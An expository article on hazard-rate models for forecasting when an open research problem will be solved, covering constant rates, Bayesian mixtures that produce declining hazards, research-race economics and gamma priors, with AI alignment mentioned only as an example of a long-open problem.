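# Constant and declining hazard rates in models of when a research problem is solved

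## Hazard rates and the constant-rate model

Hazard-rate models are statistical models of how long something lasts before a single event ends it. Actuaries apply them to human lives, and engineers apply them to machine parts. Forecasters also apply them to research problems, where the event is a solution and the "lifetime" is the time the problem stays open. The models are most attractive when a forecaster knows how many years people have worked on a problem without success but does not understand it well enough to judge how close anyone is to solving it. This may be the case for an old conjecture in mathematics or for the alignment problem in artificial intelligence (how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend).

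In the simplest model, a problem that has stood unsolved for 20 years has the same chance of being solved in the next 10 or 20 years as it had at the start. This result depends on two separate assumptions, that the yearly chance of a solution is constant and that the forecaster knows what it is. In other models, the 20 years could raise the chance because the work has brought the answer nearer, or lower it because the failure is a sign that the problem is hard.

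### Survival, hazard and the forecast formula

The models simplify research by assuming that a problem is either solved or unsolved at any date, and that it goes from unsolved to solved at a single moment. They leave out partial results, solutions that hold only under extra conditions, and claims that don't hold up. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* recounts the case of cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature, but most attempts to replicate the result failed. Anyone keeping a list of open problems that year would have had to decide whether cold fusion still belonged on it.

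The survival function S(t) is the probability that the problem is still unsolved t years after work on it began. It starts at 1 and never rises.

The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per year of a solution at time t, given that the problem is still unsolved then. This condition distinguishes the hazard rate from the unconditional probability of a solution in a given year. A problem may be very unlikely to be solved in its 90th year because someone will probably have solved it long before, but if it is still unsolved by then, its hazard rate may be as high as in earlier years.

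A hazard rate also differs from a probability. Over a short period of Δ years, the chance of a solution is close to h(t) × Δ, but this approximation becomes less accurate over longer periods. A constant rate of 0.05 per year gives a 4.88% probability of a solution within one year. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed 1, as it would for a problem that people expect to solve within months. Here, "5% a year" always means a rate of 0.05 per year.

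The survival function follows from the hazard rate in a few steps. To be unsolved at time t + Δ, a problem must be unsolved at time t and then get through the next short stretch, so S(t + Δ) is approximately S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δ). Starting from S(0) = 1 and repeating the step up to time t gives a long product of factors, each slightly below 1. As the stretches shrink, that product approaches the exponential of minus the sum of all the h(t)Δ terms. The sum is the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t. Its name is the cumulative hazard, written Λ(t), and so

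S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)).

The probability of survival decays exponentially with the area under the hazard curve, as Ord (2023) notes in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer.

Now the forecast. The forecaster knows that the problem has gone unsolved for an elapsed time t0 and wants the chance of a solution within a horizon of H further years. The probability of a solution between t0 and t0 + H, seen from the very beginning, is S(t0) − S(t0 + H). But the forecaster is not standing at the beginning, and has already learned that the problem reached t0 unsolved, which had probability S(t0). Dividing by that gives

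P = 1 − S(t0 + H) / S(t0).

In terms of the cumulative hazard, the same formula is P = 1 − exp(−[Λ(t0 + H) − Λ(t0)]). It includes only the hazard that accumulates between now and the horizon. Past years can affect the forecast only through what they imply about the future hazard rate. To infer that rate from them, a forecaster needs some view of whether and how h(t) changes over time.

A hazard rate can rise, stay constant or fall over time. In a blog post on the lifetimes of technologies, Cook gives an example of each. People have a hazard rate that rises with age, so the older a person is, the fewer years they can expect to have left. Atoms of a radioactive element have a constant hazard rate. Technologies have a hazard rate inversely proportional to their age if their lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, whose survival function falls as a power of time. The constant case is the natural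 place to start because it is the border between the other two.

### The exponential model

A constant hazard rate is what one gets from a large number of small, independent attempts. Suppose that researchers make n attempts on a problem every year, that each has the same small chance p of success, and that no attempt changes the prospects of any other. The probability that every attempt fails for t years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself nt times. For small p this is very nearly exp(−npt). Writing λ for the product np, the expected number of successes per year if the attempts simply went on, gives

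S(t) = exp(−λt).

The constant-rate (exponential) model has a hazard rate of λ at every date, so the cumulative hazard at time t is λt. The solution rate λ depends on both the problem and the amount of effort people put into it.

The approximation is close. With 500 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, λ is 0.05, and the exact product and the exponential agree on the ten-year chance to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Even with five attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the exact product gives 39.5% over ten years and the exponential gives 39.3%. The attempts can also come from different teams. If ten groups work independently and each has a solution rate of 0.5% a year, their rates add up to 5% a year for the field.

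The half-life is the time over which the survival function drops by half. Setting exp(−λt) equal to ½ gives t = ln 2 / λ. At 5% a year the half-life is 13.9 years, and at 1% a year it is 69.3 years. The average wait is 1/λ, or 20 years and 100 years at the same two rates. It is longer than the half-life because a few problems take very long to solve and pull the average up.

Putting the exponential survival function into the forecast formula produces the result promised at the start:

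P = 1 − exp(−λ(t0 + H)) / exp(−λt0) = 1 − exp(−λH).

The elapsed time t0 cancels, so the distribution of the time remaining is the same however much time has already passed. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and the exponential is the only continuous distribution of waiting times that has it. From any date at which the problem is still open, the median wait is one half-life.

For the 20-year-old problem, a known solution rate of 5% a year gives a 39.3% chance of a solution in the next 10 years and a 63.2% chance in the next 20. At a known rate of 1% a year, the chances are 9.5% and 18.1%. Doubling the horizon less than doubles the chance, slightly so at 1% and much more so at 5%, because the problem can be solved in the second decade only if it wasn't solved in the first.

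The following figures, all for a rate of 5% a year, show the cancellation at work on problems of very different ages.

| Years already unsolved (t0) | S(t0) | S(t0 + 10) | S(t0 + 20) | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 57.7% | 35.0% | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 0.0045% | 0.0028% | 0.0017% | 39.3% | 63.2% |

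The survival probabilities differ by a factor of 20,000 between the top row and the bottom one, but the ratio within each row is the same. In the middle row, the chance, seen from year 0, that someone solves the problem between years 20 and 30 is 36.8% − 22.3%, or about 14.5%. A forecaster who knows that the problem is still unsolved at year 20 must instead use the conditional probability, 39.3%.

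Memorylessness means that 20 years without a solution make the problem neither more nor less likely to be solved in the next year, just as a run of tails doesn't change a fair coin's chance of landing heads. A forecast that uses a known constant rate therefore doesn't need the date when work began, which is unclear for many problems.

There is reason to doubt the bottom row. If the solution rate is 5% a year, the chance that a problem stays open for 200 years is about 1 in 22,000. At 1% a year, it is 13.5%. Most people who found a problem still unsolved after 200 years of steady work would sooner doubt the 5% rate than believe they had found such a rare case. The exponential model doesn't allow for that doubt because it treats the rate as known.

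### Constant rates in the economics of research races

Economists used the exponential model for research well before forecasters did, to study how competition affects research spending. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, models identical firms competing for a prize that only the first to finish receives. Each firm's spending sets its hazard rate, and because the firms' completion times are independent, their rates add up as described above. Lee (1979), in a doctoral thesis, describes a firm as buying an exponential distribution with a single payment. A firm that pays more can expect to introduce the new technology sooner, but the date is still random.

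Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model in a paper that kept his title, *Market Structure and Innovation*. They changed the costs so that firms pay continuously until one of them succeeds. This change alone reversed one of Loury's main findings, and each firm now spends more as the number of rivals grows, rather than less. Both models use the exponential distribution, so the hazard rate is constant for given spending.

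A constant hazard rate is convenient because a firm that has not yet won after ten years faces the same decision it faced on the first day, so the economist has to solve for its spending only once. In Lee and Wilde's model, as Hussain points out, spending stays level for as long as the race lasts. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objects that in such races a firm's past research is irrelevant to its present efforts, so knowledge has no value. In his own model, the hazard rate is the sum of a term that depends on current effort and a term that depends on the firm's accumulated knowledge. Removing the knowledge term gives the memoryless race again, and he compares the two to measure how restrictive the older assumption was.

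Economists have long used constant hazard rates in models of innovation. Fethke and Birch (1982), in *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation*, called the memoryless exponential the usual choice in the literature on product innovation, and *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) still describes dynamic models of patent races as often memoryless. This widespread use is not evidence that real research problems have constant hazard rates. The economists were studying rivalry and took the rate as given, whereas a forecaster has the difficult task of estimating it from how long a problem has gone unsolved.

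### Where the rate comes from

The exponential model turns a solution rate into a forecast. It offers no way to obtain the rate, and the obvious method fails badly.

Maximum likelihood, the obvious way to estimate λ, picks the value that makes the observed record most probable. The probability of 20 years without a solution is exp(−20λ), which is highest at λ = 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore exactly zero, which implies a 0% chance of a solution over any future period. The estimate would be the same after any length of time without a solution. Ord notes that if a system has not failed in n trials, the sample mean 0/n likewise gives a failure probability of exactly zero, although presumably nobody can be that certain. Reliability engineers call this the problem of zero-failure data, and it arises whenever they must estimate a failure rate for equipment that has not failed yet.

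A common workaround is to set the rate to one over the elapsed time. For the 20-year-old problem, this gives 1/20, or 5% a year, which leads to the 39.3% and 63.2% calculated above. This would be the maximum-likelihood estimate if someone had solved the problem exactly 20 years after work began, because the likelihood would then be λ exp(−20λ), which is highest at λ = 1/20. Using that estimate for a problem that is still open counts a success that has not happened.

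Other ways of choosing the rate are just as defensible. A forecaster might choose the rate at which 20 years of failure would have had a 50% probability, which is ln 2 / 20, or about 3.5% a year. The chance of a solution is then 29.3% in the next 10 years and 50% in the next 20. A cautious forecaster might instead choose the highest plausible rate, for example the highest at which 20 years of failure would have had at least a 5% probability. That rate is about 15% a year, which gives a 78% chance of a solution in 10 years. Rates near zero fit the record better than any of these. Based on the 20 years alone, the ten-year forecast could therefore lie almost anywhere between 0% and 78%. The record also does little to separate moderate rates from low ones, since it is only 2.2 times as probable at 1% a year as at 5%.

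A forecaster who sets the hazard rate at one over the elapsed time will use 10% a year at year 10, 5% at year 20 and, if the problem is still open, 2.5% at year 40. Each forecast uses the exponential model, but together they are inconsistent with it, because the rate in that model never changes. The forecaster is in effect using a declining hazard rate without giving a reason for it. There may be good reasons for a decline, but they can't be derived from a known constant rate.

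The remaining option is to take the rate from other problems. For example, a half-life of about 117 years for mathematical conjectures corresponds to a rate of roughly 0.6% a year. This works to the extent that the new problem resembles the old ones, and an average rate for a varied collection of problems may fit few of them.

### When a constant, known rate is fair

Radioactive decay meets every condition of the constant-rate model. Physicists have measured the half-lives of common isotopes on enormous numbers of identical atoms, and atoms do not wear out. An atom of a known isotope that has lasted a thousand years is therefore as likely to decay in the next year as a new one.

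Research has a close to constant hazard rate only in special circumstances. The volume of work has to be fairly steady, and failed attempts must neither teach researchers much nor use up the supply of promising ideas, since either would make the rate change over time. A constant rate would be a reasonable assumption for random screening of compounds from a very large chemical library, with a hit rate that chemists have measured on many similar targets, but not for a deep theoretical problem on which each generation builds on the last.

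A constant-rate model can still give a good short forecast if the hazard rate changes slightly. If the rate falls linearly from 5% to 4% a year over the next decade, the cumulative hazard is 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the chance of a solution is 36.2% instead of 39.3%. Few forecasters know their starting rate precisely enough for that difference to matter. Using the wrong rate causes a much larger error, since the chance over the decade is 39.3% at a constant 5% a year but 9.5% at 1%.

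Assuming a known constant rate above zero also means assuming that the problem has a solution people can find, because the survival function then falls toward zero. At 5% a year, the chance of a solution within a century is 99.3%. Hussain credits this observation to Choi (1991), whose *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* models a race in which the competitors do not know the true rate. Hussain's example of a race that suits the older models is the one Eli Lilly organised in the 1970s to make synthetic human insulin with recombinant DNA. The work had four stages, and people thought each was technically feasible and doubted only how long it would take. Even there, the constant rate applies to each stage rather than to the whole project, because the project could not finish before the fourth stage. With cold fusion, nobody could take feasibility for granted, and each year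 without a confirmed result was a reason to think that the rate might be zero.

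## Why an unknown constant rate gives a declining hazard

A forecaster who does not know the solution rate can take a weighted average of several possible rates. This average is the effective hazard, the hazard rate the forecaster should use. It falls with each year that passes without a solution, even though each possible rate is constant and the problem itself does not change.

### Two possible rates

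Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to have a solution rate of 10% a year or 0.5% a year. The rate might be 10% if the problem needs only a clever use of existing methods, and 0.5% if it needs methods nobody has invented. When work begins, the effective hazard is the average of the two rates, 5.25% a year.

Twenty years later the problem is still open. If its rate was 10%, it had a 13.5% chance of staying open that long, and if its rate was 0.5%, it had a 90.5% chance. Bayes' rule tells the forecaster to multiply each starting weight by these probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The weight on the fast rate becomes

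(0.5 × 0.135) / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 0.905) = 13.0%.

The odds on the fast rate of 10% a year against the slow rate of 0.5% start at even. Each year without a solution multiplies them by exp(−0.095), or about 0.91, so they halve roughly every seven years and reach about 1 to 6.7 by year 20. The fast rate then has a probability of 13.0%, and the effective hazard is 0.130 × 10% + 0.870 × 0.5%, or 1.74% a year, a third of its starting value.

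The forecaster takes a weighted average of the chances of a solution under the two rates. Over the next 10 years, the chance is 63.2% at the fast rate and 4.9% at the slow one, which gives an average of 12.5%. Over the next 20 years, the chances are 86.5% and 9.5%, which gives an average of 19.5%. The same steps give the figures for other ages.

| Years already unsolved | Weight on the 10% rate | Effective hazard per year | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
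|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.25% | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 27.9% | 3.15% | 21.1% | 31.0% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 1.74% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| 30 | 5.5% | 1.02% | 8.1% | 13.7% |
| 40 | 2.2% | 0.71% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| 60 | 0.3% | 0.53% | 5.1% | 9.8% |

In the exponential model with a known rate, the last two columns would not change from row to row. Here the forecasts change, but they all follow from one set of starting weights. A forecaster who lowers the rate this way over the years is therefore consistent, unlike one who keeps re-estimating a supposedly constant rate.

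Averaging the rates too early leads to large errors. A forecaster who took the starting average of 5.25% and treated it as known would give the 20-year-old problem a 40.8% chance of a solution in 10 years and a 65.0% chance in 20. Both figures are more than three times too high, because they ignore what 20 years without a solution imply about the rate. *Asymptotic behavior of a general class of mixture failure rates*, a paper on reliability theory, contains the same warning that an ordinary average over the possible failure rates is not the failure rate of the mixture, because a failure rate applies only to things that have not yet failed.

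Updating the average rate and then holding it constant removes most of the error. At a constant 1.74% a year, the chances of a solution are 15.9% over 10 years and 29.3% over 20. These are still too high because of Jensen's inequality. At a constant rate λ, the chance of a solution within H years is 1 − exp(−λH), which rises more and more slowly as λ grows. Over 20 years, raising the rate from 0.5% to 1.74% adds about 16 percentage points to the chance for each point of extra rate, while raising it from 1.74% to 10% adds only about 7. Possible rates above the average therefore raise the forecast by less than those below it lower the forecast, so the average of the chances is below the chance at the average rate.

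As the table shows, the effective hazard falls from 1.74% to 1.02% by year 30 and 0.71% by year 40 if the problem remains open, so holding it constant at 1.74% makes the 20-year forecast too high. The hazard averages 1.09% over those 20 years, and a constant rate of 1.09% gives the correct forecast of 19.5%. The error is small over short horizons because the hazard has little time to fall. For a one-year forecast, a constant 1.74% gives 1.72% and the full calculation gives 1.67%.

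### How fast the effective hazard falls

The decline does not depend on having two rates or on the particular numbers. For any set of possible constant rates, write E₀ for an average that uses the starting weights. The probability that the problem is still unsolved after t years is the average of the exponential survival functions:

S(t) = E₀[exp(−λt)].

The hazard rate is the speed at which S(t) falls, divided by S(t), so

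h(t) = E₀[λ exp(−λt)] / E₀[exp(−λt)].

Multiplying by the survival probability exp(−λt) and dividing by its average is Bayes' rule, as in the example. The fraction is therefore the average of λ under the updated weights, E[λ given no solution by t]. Differentiating it gives

h'(t) = −(E[λ² given no solution by t] − h(t)²) = −Var(λ given no solution by t).

The effective hazard falls at a speed equal to the current variance of the rate. Because variance is never negative, the effective hazard cannot rise while the individual rates stay constant.

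In the two-rate example, both rates start 4.75 percentage points away from their average. The variance is 0.0475², or about 0.0023, so the hazard initially falls by 0.23 percentage points a year. By year 20 the forecaster is fairly confident that the slow rate is the true one, so the variance is smaller and the hazard falls by 0.10 points a year. By year 40 it falls by 0.02 points a year.

Demographers have long known a more general form of this result. *Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014), a review of the mathematics of populations whose members differ in hidden ways, proves that the change in a population's hazard equals the average change in its members' hazards minus the variance of those hazards. When every member's hazard is constant, the average change is zero, so the population's hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance.

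Lesniewski (2026), in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, applies the same identity to home loans. When interest rates drop, the borrowers quickest to refinance pay off their mortgages first. The prepayment rate of the remaining pool then declines, even if refinancing is as attractive as before. Traders call this burnout, and Lesniewski describes it as one of the most robust features of mortgage data. He points out that differences between borrowers are enough to produce it, even if no borrower becomes less willing to refinance.

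Lesniewski also explains why the variance matters by comparing the result with the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part from selection and a part from changes in individuals. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and fitness. In a hazard model the trait is the hazard rate, which also determines the chance of surviving. The selection part is therefore the covariance of the hazard rate with itself, which is its variance, with a minus sign because a higher rate means a lower chance of surviving.

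The hazard can fall fastest some time after the start. With two possible rates, it falls fastest when their weights are equal, because the variance is greatest then. Suppose the forecaster begins with a 90% weight on the 10% rate and 10% on the 0.5% rate. The effective hazard starts at 9.05% and at first falls slowly, because the forecaster is nearly sure of the fast rate. The decline is steepest around year 23, when the weights reach 50% each.

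The hazard stops declining only when the variance reaches zero, meaning the forecaster is certain of the rate. As years pass without a solution, the lowest rate with any starting weight gains weight relative to all the others, so the effective hazard levels off at that rate. In the two-rate example, it approaches 0.5% a year and has already fallen to 0.53% by year 60. From then on, the hazard is almost constant, as in the exponential model.

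If the lowest possible rate is zero, there may be no solution to find, and the effective hazard falls toward zero. For example, a forecaster might start with a 20% weight on a rate of zero and an 80% weight on 10% a year. After 20 years without a solution, the weight on zero has risen to 65%. The effective hazard has fallen from 8% to 3.5% a year, and the chance that anyone will ever solve the problem has fallen from 80% to 35%.

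### Updating beliefs and losing the easy problems

The weights, which so far have stood for one forecaster's beliefs about one problem, can also stand for the makeup of a large collection of problems. If a list of 1,000 open problems has 500 with a solution rate of 10% a year and 500 with a rate of 0.5%, about 68 of the fast problems and 452 of the slow ones will still be open after 20 years. The fast problems will then make up 68 out of 520, or 13.0%, the same weight the forecaster reached by Bayes' rule. In the following 10 years, researchers will solve about 43 of the remaining fast problems and 22 of the slow ones, which is 65 out of 520, or 12.5%.

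The two calculations agree because they use the same formula. In Vaupel and Missov's version, each type's share of the survivors is its original share multiplied by its survival probability and divided by the survival probability of the whole population. Replacing "share" with "degree of belief" gives Bayes' rule. Ord likewise observes that the mathematics of the Lindy effect is the same whether the effect arises from a forecaster's uncertainty or from real differences within a population.

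*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000; first published in 1963) provides good evidence for the selection interpretation. Proschan studied the times between successive failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet airplanes. When he pooled the times from the whole fleet, the failure rate seemed to decrease, as if an air conditioner became more reliable the longer it had run since its last failure. When he examined each airplane separately, the times followed an exponential distribution, which means a constant failure rate, but the rate differed from plane to plane. The apparent improvement came entirely from pooling planes with different rates, because most of the short times came from planes with high rates and most of the long times came from planes with low rates.

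Each air conditioner failed many times, so Proschan could estimate a rate for each plane and separate the two explanations. A research problem is solved at most once, which makes it much harder to tell selection from a real decline in the solution rate.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses*, by the demographers Vaupel and Yashin (1985), collects other cases in which selection can mislead. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person's risk may fall with time, but the same pattern could arise if some people have a constant high risk and others a constant low one. In the paper's numerical example, 80% of a population has a rate of 6% a year and 20% has a rate of 1%. The hazard for the whole population starts at 5% and, by the paper's formula, falls to 4.0% after 20 years and 1.4% after 75.

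Vaupel and Yashin's example closest to research is the search for oil. Over the century before they wrote, finding a given amount of oil had taken more and more effort, measured in money or in feet drilled. They suggest that explorers probably found the largest and most accessible fields first. This selection could make oil harder to find even if geologists were getting better at their work. They offer the example as an analogy and do not test it against drilling records. Similarly, the rate of solutions to a list of open problems might fall even if the researchers are as capable as ever.

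Selection also makes recently solved problems unrepresentative of those still open. Vaupel and Missov give a formula for the average frailty of those who die at a given age, which is higher than the average among everyone alive at that age. Similarly, if each problem has a constant solution rate, the average rate among problems solved at a given moment equals the average among open problems plus the variance of their rates divided by that average. In the list of 1,000 problems, those still open at year 20 have an average rate of 1.74% a year, while those solved at that moment have an average rate of 7.6%. A forecaster who studied only the latest successes would greatly overestimate the chances of solving the remaining problems.

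In a list of 1,000 problems, anyone can check the falling hazard by counting solutions. For a single problem, the falling hazard describes what a forecaster should believe, and two people with different information can rightly use different effective hazards. To apply the list's figures to one problem, a forecaster has to treat it as a random draw from the list. Someone who knows that unusually able people are drawn to the problem, or that they have already tried and failed to solve it, should not treat it that way.

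### A continuous range of rates

Two rates are a convenient simplification, but few forecasters would rule out everything in between. Ord considers an atom of an unknown radioactive isotope. The atom has a constant chance of decaying each year, but the observer doesn't know what that chance is and regards every value from 0 up to some maximum K as equally likely. The survival function is the average of all the exponential curves in that range:

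S(t) = (1/K) × ∫₀ᴷ exp(−λt) dλ = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt).

Dividing the speed at which this curve falls by its height gives the effective hazard,

h(t) = 1/t − K / (exp(Kt) − 1).

The hazard starts at K/2, the middle of the range. Once Kt is well above 1, the second term is negligible and the hazard is very close to 1/t. The survival function is then close to 1/(Kt), so it falls as a power of time, like a Pareto curve.

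For a problem that has been open for 20 years, a hazard of 1/t is 5% a year, the same as in the workaround of setting a constant rate at one over the elapsed time. Ord's derivation justifies this figure, which the workaround did not, but it gives lower forecasts because the hazard keeps falling as 1/t. If a problem has been open for t0 years, the chance of a solution in the next H years is H/(t0 + H). For the 20-year-old problem, this is 33.3% in the next 10 years and 50% in the next 20, compared with 39.3% and 63.2% at a constant 5%. The median remaining time always equals the time already elapsed.

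The maximum K has little effect once it is large enough. The ten-year forecast is 33.3% whether K is 50% or 100% a year, because a problem with a rate above 50% would almost certainly have been solved within the first 20 years, so those rates carry almost no weight by then. Lower values of K do matter. With K at 10% a year, the effective hazard at year 20 is 3.4%, and the chance of a solution is 26.7% over the next 10 years and 43.2% over the next 20.

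The atom does not change as its effective hazard falls. Ord describes the gain in robustness as evidential rather than causal, since the observer has learned that the atom probably belongs to a stable isotope. Similarly, a problem's effective hazard can fall for decades while its true solution rate stays constant.

A hazard of 1/t can keep falling toward zero only because the range of possible rates extends to zero. Ord notes that if the observer is certain the rate is above some minimum ε, the curve eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades. For a wide uniform range that starts at ε, the effective hazard is approximately ε + 1/t. With a minimum of 0.5% a year, the hazard is 5.5% at year 20, 1.0% at year 200 and 0.6% at year 1,000. The minimum makes little difference at year 20, and the two terms are not equal until year 200.

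The choice of starting weights makes a much bigger difference for a problem that is only 20 years old, as the following comparison shows.

| Starting beliefs about the yearly rate | Average rate at the start | Effective hazard at year 20 | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 0.5%, equally likely | 5.25% | 1.74% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| 10% or 0.5%, with 90% on the fast rate | 9.05% | 5.95% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
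| 6% or 4%, equally likely | 5.00% | 4.80% | 37.8% | 61.0% |
| Anything from 0% to 10%, equally likely | 5.00% | 3.43% | 26.7% | 43.2% |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 50.0% | 5.00% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Three of these forecasters start with an average rate of about 5%, but after the same 20 years of failure their ten-year forecasts range from 12.5% to 37.8%, because some of them began with a wider spread of beliefs about the rate than others. Someone who is sure that the rate is between 4% and 6% learns almost nothing from 20 years of failure, so the exponential model is a good approximation for them. The variance result guarantees that the effective hazard will fall, but the size of the fall depends on a judgement about the possible rates, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

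Very long records reduce this dependence somewhat. Abbring and van den Berg, in *The Unobserved Heterogeneity Distribution in Duration Analysis*, show that in a large class of models the distribution of rates among survivors comes to resemble a gamma distribution, often quickly, whatever its initial shape. This is one reason statisticians often start with a gamma distribution, which also gives simple formulas.

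### Research races with an unknown rate

In the economics of research, an unknown rate changes what people do as well as what they expect. This effect could not arise in the early models of research races, because the firms in them knew the hazard rates.

Choi removed that assumption and asked how a firm should react when a rival completes an intermediate stage of the project. The rival's success is discouraging because the rival is now ahead and more likely to win. But it is also a sign that the project is easier than it seemed, a reaction Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models had only the discouraging effect, because a firm that already knows the hazard rate learns nothing about it from a rival. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances. A firm that expects its success to encourage competitors has a reason to keep it secret, and Choi offers the model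 as a possible explanation for why firms sometimes shelve innovations.

The two-rate example shows how strong the encouraging effect can be. Suppose a project has two stages with the same unknown rate, either 10% or 0.5% a year, and the first stage has been unsolved for 20 years. The weight on the fast rate is 13.0%. If a rival then completes the first stage, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the corresponding rate, since a success is 20 times as likely at 10% as at 0.5%. The weight on the fast rate jumps to 75%, and the effective hazard for the second stage is 7.6% a year, more than four times the first stage's hazard just before the success. A single success can thus reverse most of the gradual decline caused by years of failure. The jump is this large only because the example assumes that both stages are equally hard. If the first stage is easy and completing it provides little evidence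 about the second, the effect is much weaker.

In Malueg and Tsutsui's (1997) *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, firms choose how much to invest at each moment without knowing how easy the innovation is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, cut their investment and may leave the race. The hazard for the whole field therefore falls both because firms lower their estimate of what each unit of effort will achieve and because they make less effort. Under the variance result, which holds effort fixed, only the estimate would fall.

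Malueg and Tsutsui find that, for given beliefs, each firm tends to invest more intensively when it has more competitors. But beliefs also change at a different speed when more firms are in the race, so it isn't clear in general whether a larger group of firms will be investing more at a later date.

Even with fixed effort, a larger field can come to have a lower effective hazard than a smaller one. Suppose twice as many independent teams work on the problem in the two-rate example, so that the possible rates for the field are 20% and 1% a year. The effective hazard starts at 10.5%, twice as high as before, but after 20 years without a solution it is 1.42%, compared with 1.74% for the smaller field. The larger field has made twice as many failed attempts, which are stronger evidence that the problem is hard. A forecaster should therefore measure elapsed time by the amount of work done, and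 should not count a decade in which nobody worked on the problem.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) examines how people decide when to give up. Each player divides effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good risky option produces successes at a constant rate λ for each player working on it, and a bad one never does. The players see each other's results. One of the paper's examples is health authorities deciding how many patients should receive a new drug that may be better than the established one or useless.

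Let p be the probability that the risky option is good. Keller and colleagues show that when N players devote all their effort to that option, p falls at speed Nλp(1 − p) until the first success, which raises p to 1. This is a special case of the variance result, with possible rates of Nλ and zero. The effective hazard is Nλp, so it falls at speed N²λ²p(1 − p), which is the variance of the unknown rate.

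A single player works on the risky option until p drops to a cut-off, then abandons it for good. Keller and colleagues give a formula for the cut-off. Suppose the safe option pays 1 a year, a good risky option pays 2 a year on average, λ is 10% a year, and the player discounts the future at 5% a year. The cut-off is then 25%. A player who starts with p at 50% will give up after 11 years without a success. If the option is good, the chance of this happening is one in three.

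Ten players who cooperate should continue until p falls to 4.5%, because all of them benefit from a success. They would abandon a good option only about 5% of the time. Players who act in their own interest stop much sooner, since each prefers to let the others do the costly experiments. In the symmetric equilibrium, all ten stop when p reaches 25%, as a person working alone would. In other equilibria, players take turns indefinitely and eventually acquire close to the efficient amount of information, but they do so too slowly.

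In this model, a group can reason soundly from the evidence and still abandon a solvable problem. After that, the hazard is zero because nobody is working on the problem. A forecaster who kept counting these idle years as failed attempts would become more and more pessimistic without any new evidence.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

In all of these models, a failed attempt suggests only that the rate may be low. Researchers usually also have to consider that they may have chosen the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this situation. A person can come up with a new approach at a cost, and the approach is valid with some probability and otherwise useless. Work on a valid approach produces a solution at a constant rate, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. The person doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the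 problem is. A materials scientist looking for a new superconductor might be in this position, unsure which crystal structure to try and how many of the possible structures would work.

If the person knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed time and, if it fails, never return to it. If the difficulty is unknown, it becomes worthwhile to return to approaches that have already failed. Wu gives an example in which each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the rate on a valid approach is 2 per unit of time if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. The person works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until time 2.12, then divides the work between both until time 2.25 before trying a third.

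The return to the first approach follows from how the beliefs change, which can be calculated from Wu's formulas. At time 1.06, the probability that the first approach is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%, and the probability that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%. The second approach then fails for an equally long time, which raises the probability that the problem is hard to 69%. Because a hard problem would partly explain the first approach's failure, the probability that the first approach is valid recovers to 43%. A new approach has meanwhile become less attractive, because it too would probably progress slowly.

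In Wu's model, the effective hazard can also rise without any success. While the person works on one approach, with possible rates of 2, 1 and 0, the variance result applies and the hazard falls from 1.13 at the start to 0.52 at time 1.06. Switching to an untried approach immediately raises it to 1.05, and the third approach starts at 0.98. The hazard falls during each approach and recovers with the next, but the recoveries shrink as evidence builds up that the problem is hard. A forecaster who knows only that a problem has been open for 20 years cannot tell whether researchers have spent that time on one exhausted idea or have just started on a new one.

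A person can also become less pessimistic about the problem itself as failures accumulate. If the person in Wu's example worked only on the first approach, the probability that the problem is hard would rise to about 60% and then fall, reaching 53% after 3 units of time. By then the approach is very likely useless, and failure on a useless approach is equally likely whether the problem is easy or hard. As a result, if hard problems are solvable, the person never stops looking for new approaches, even if the problem would not have been worth starting had they known it was hard. If hard problems are impossible, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying, and after trying them the person works only on the old ones.

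## Gamma uncertainty and the Pareto-like curve

A forecaster can use a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, as a prior over all positive solution rates. The resulting formulas are simple enough for a pocket calculator. The exponential model is a limiting case of this approach, and several popular forecasting rules, including Laplace's rule of succession, are closely related to it.

### From gamma weights to a survival curve

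Under a gamma distribution, the weight on rates near λ is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × exp(−βλ).

The shape parameter α has no units, and β is measured in years. The average rate is α/β, so α = 1 and β = 20 give an average of 5% a year.

The survival function is again the average of exp(−λt) over all the possible rates. The total area under the curve λ^(α−1) exp(−βλ) is Γ(α)/β^α, where Γ(α), the gamma function, depends only on α. Multiplying the curve by exp(−λt) replaces β with β + t, so the area becomes Γ(α)/(β + t)^α. The average is the second area divided by the first:

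S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α.

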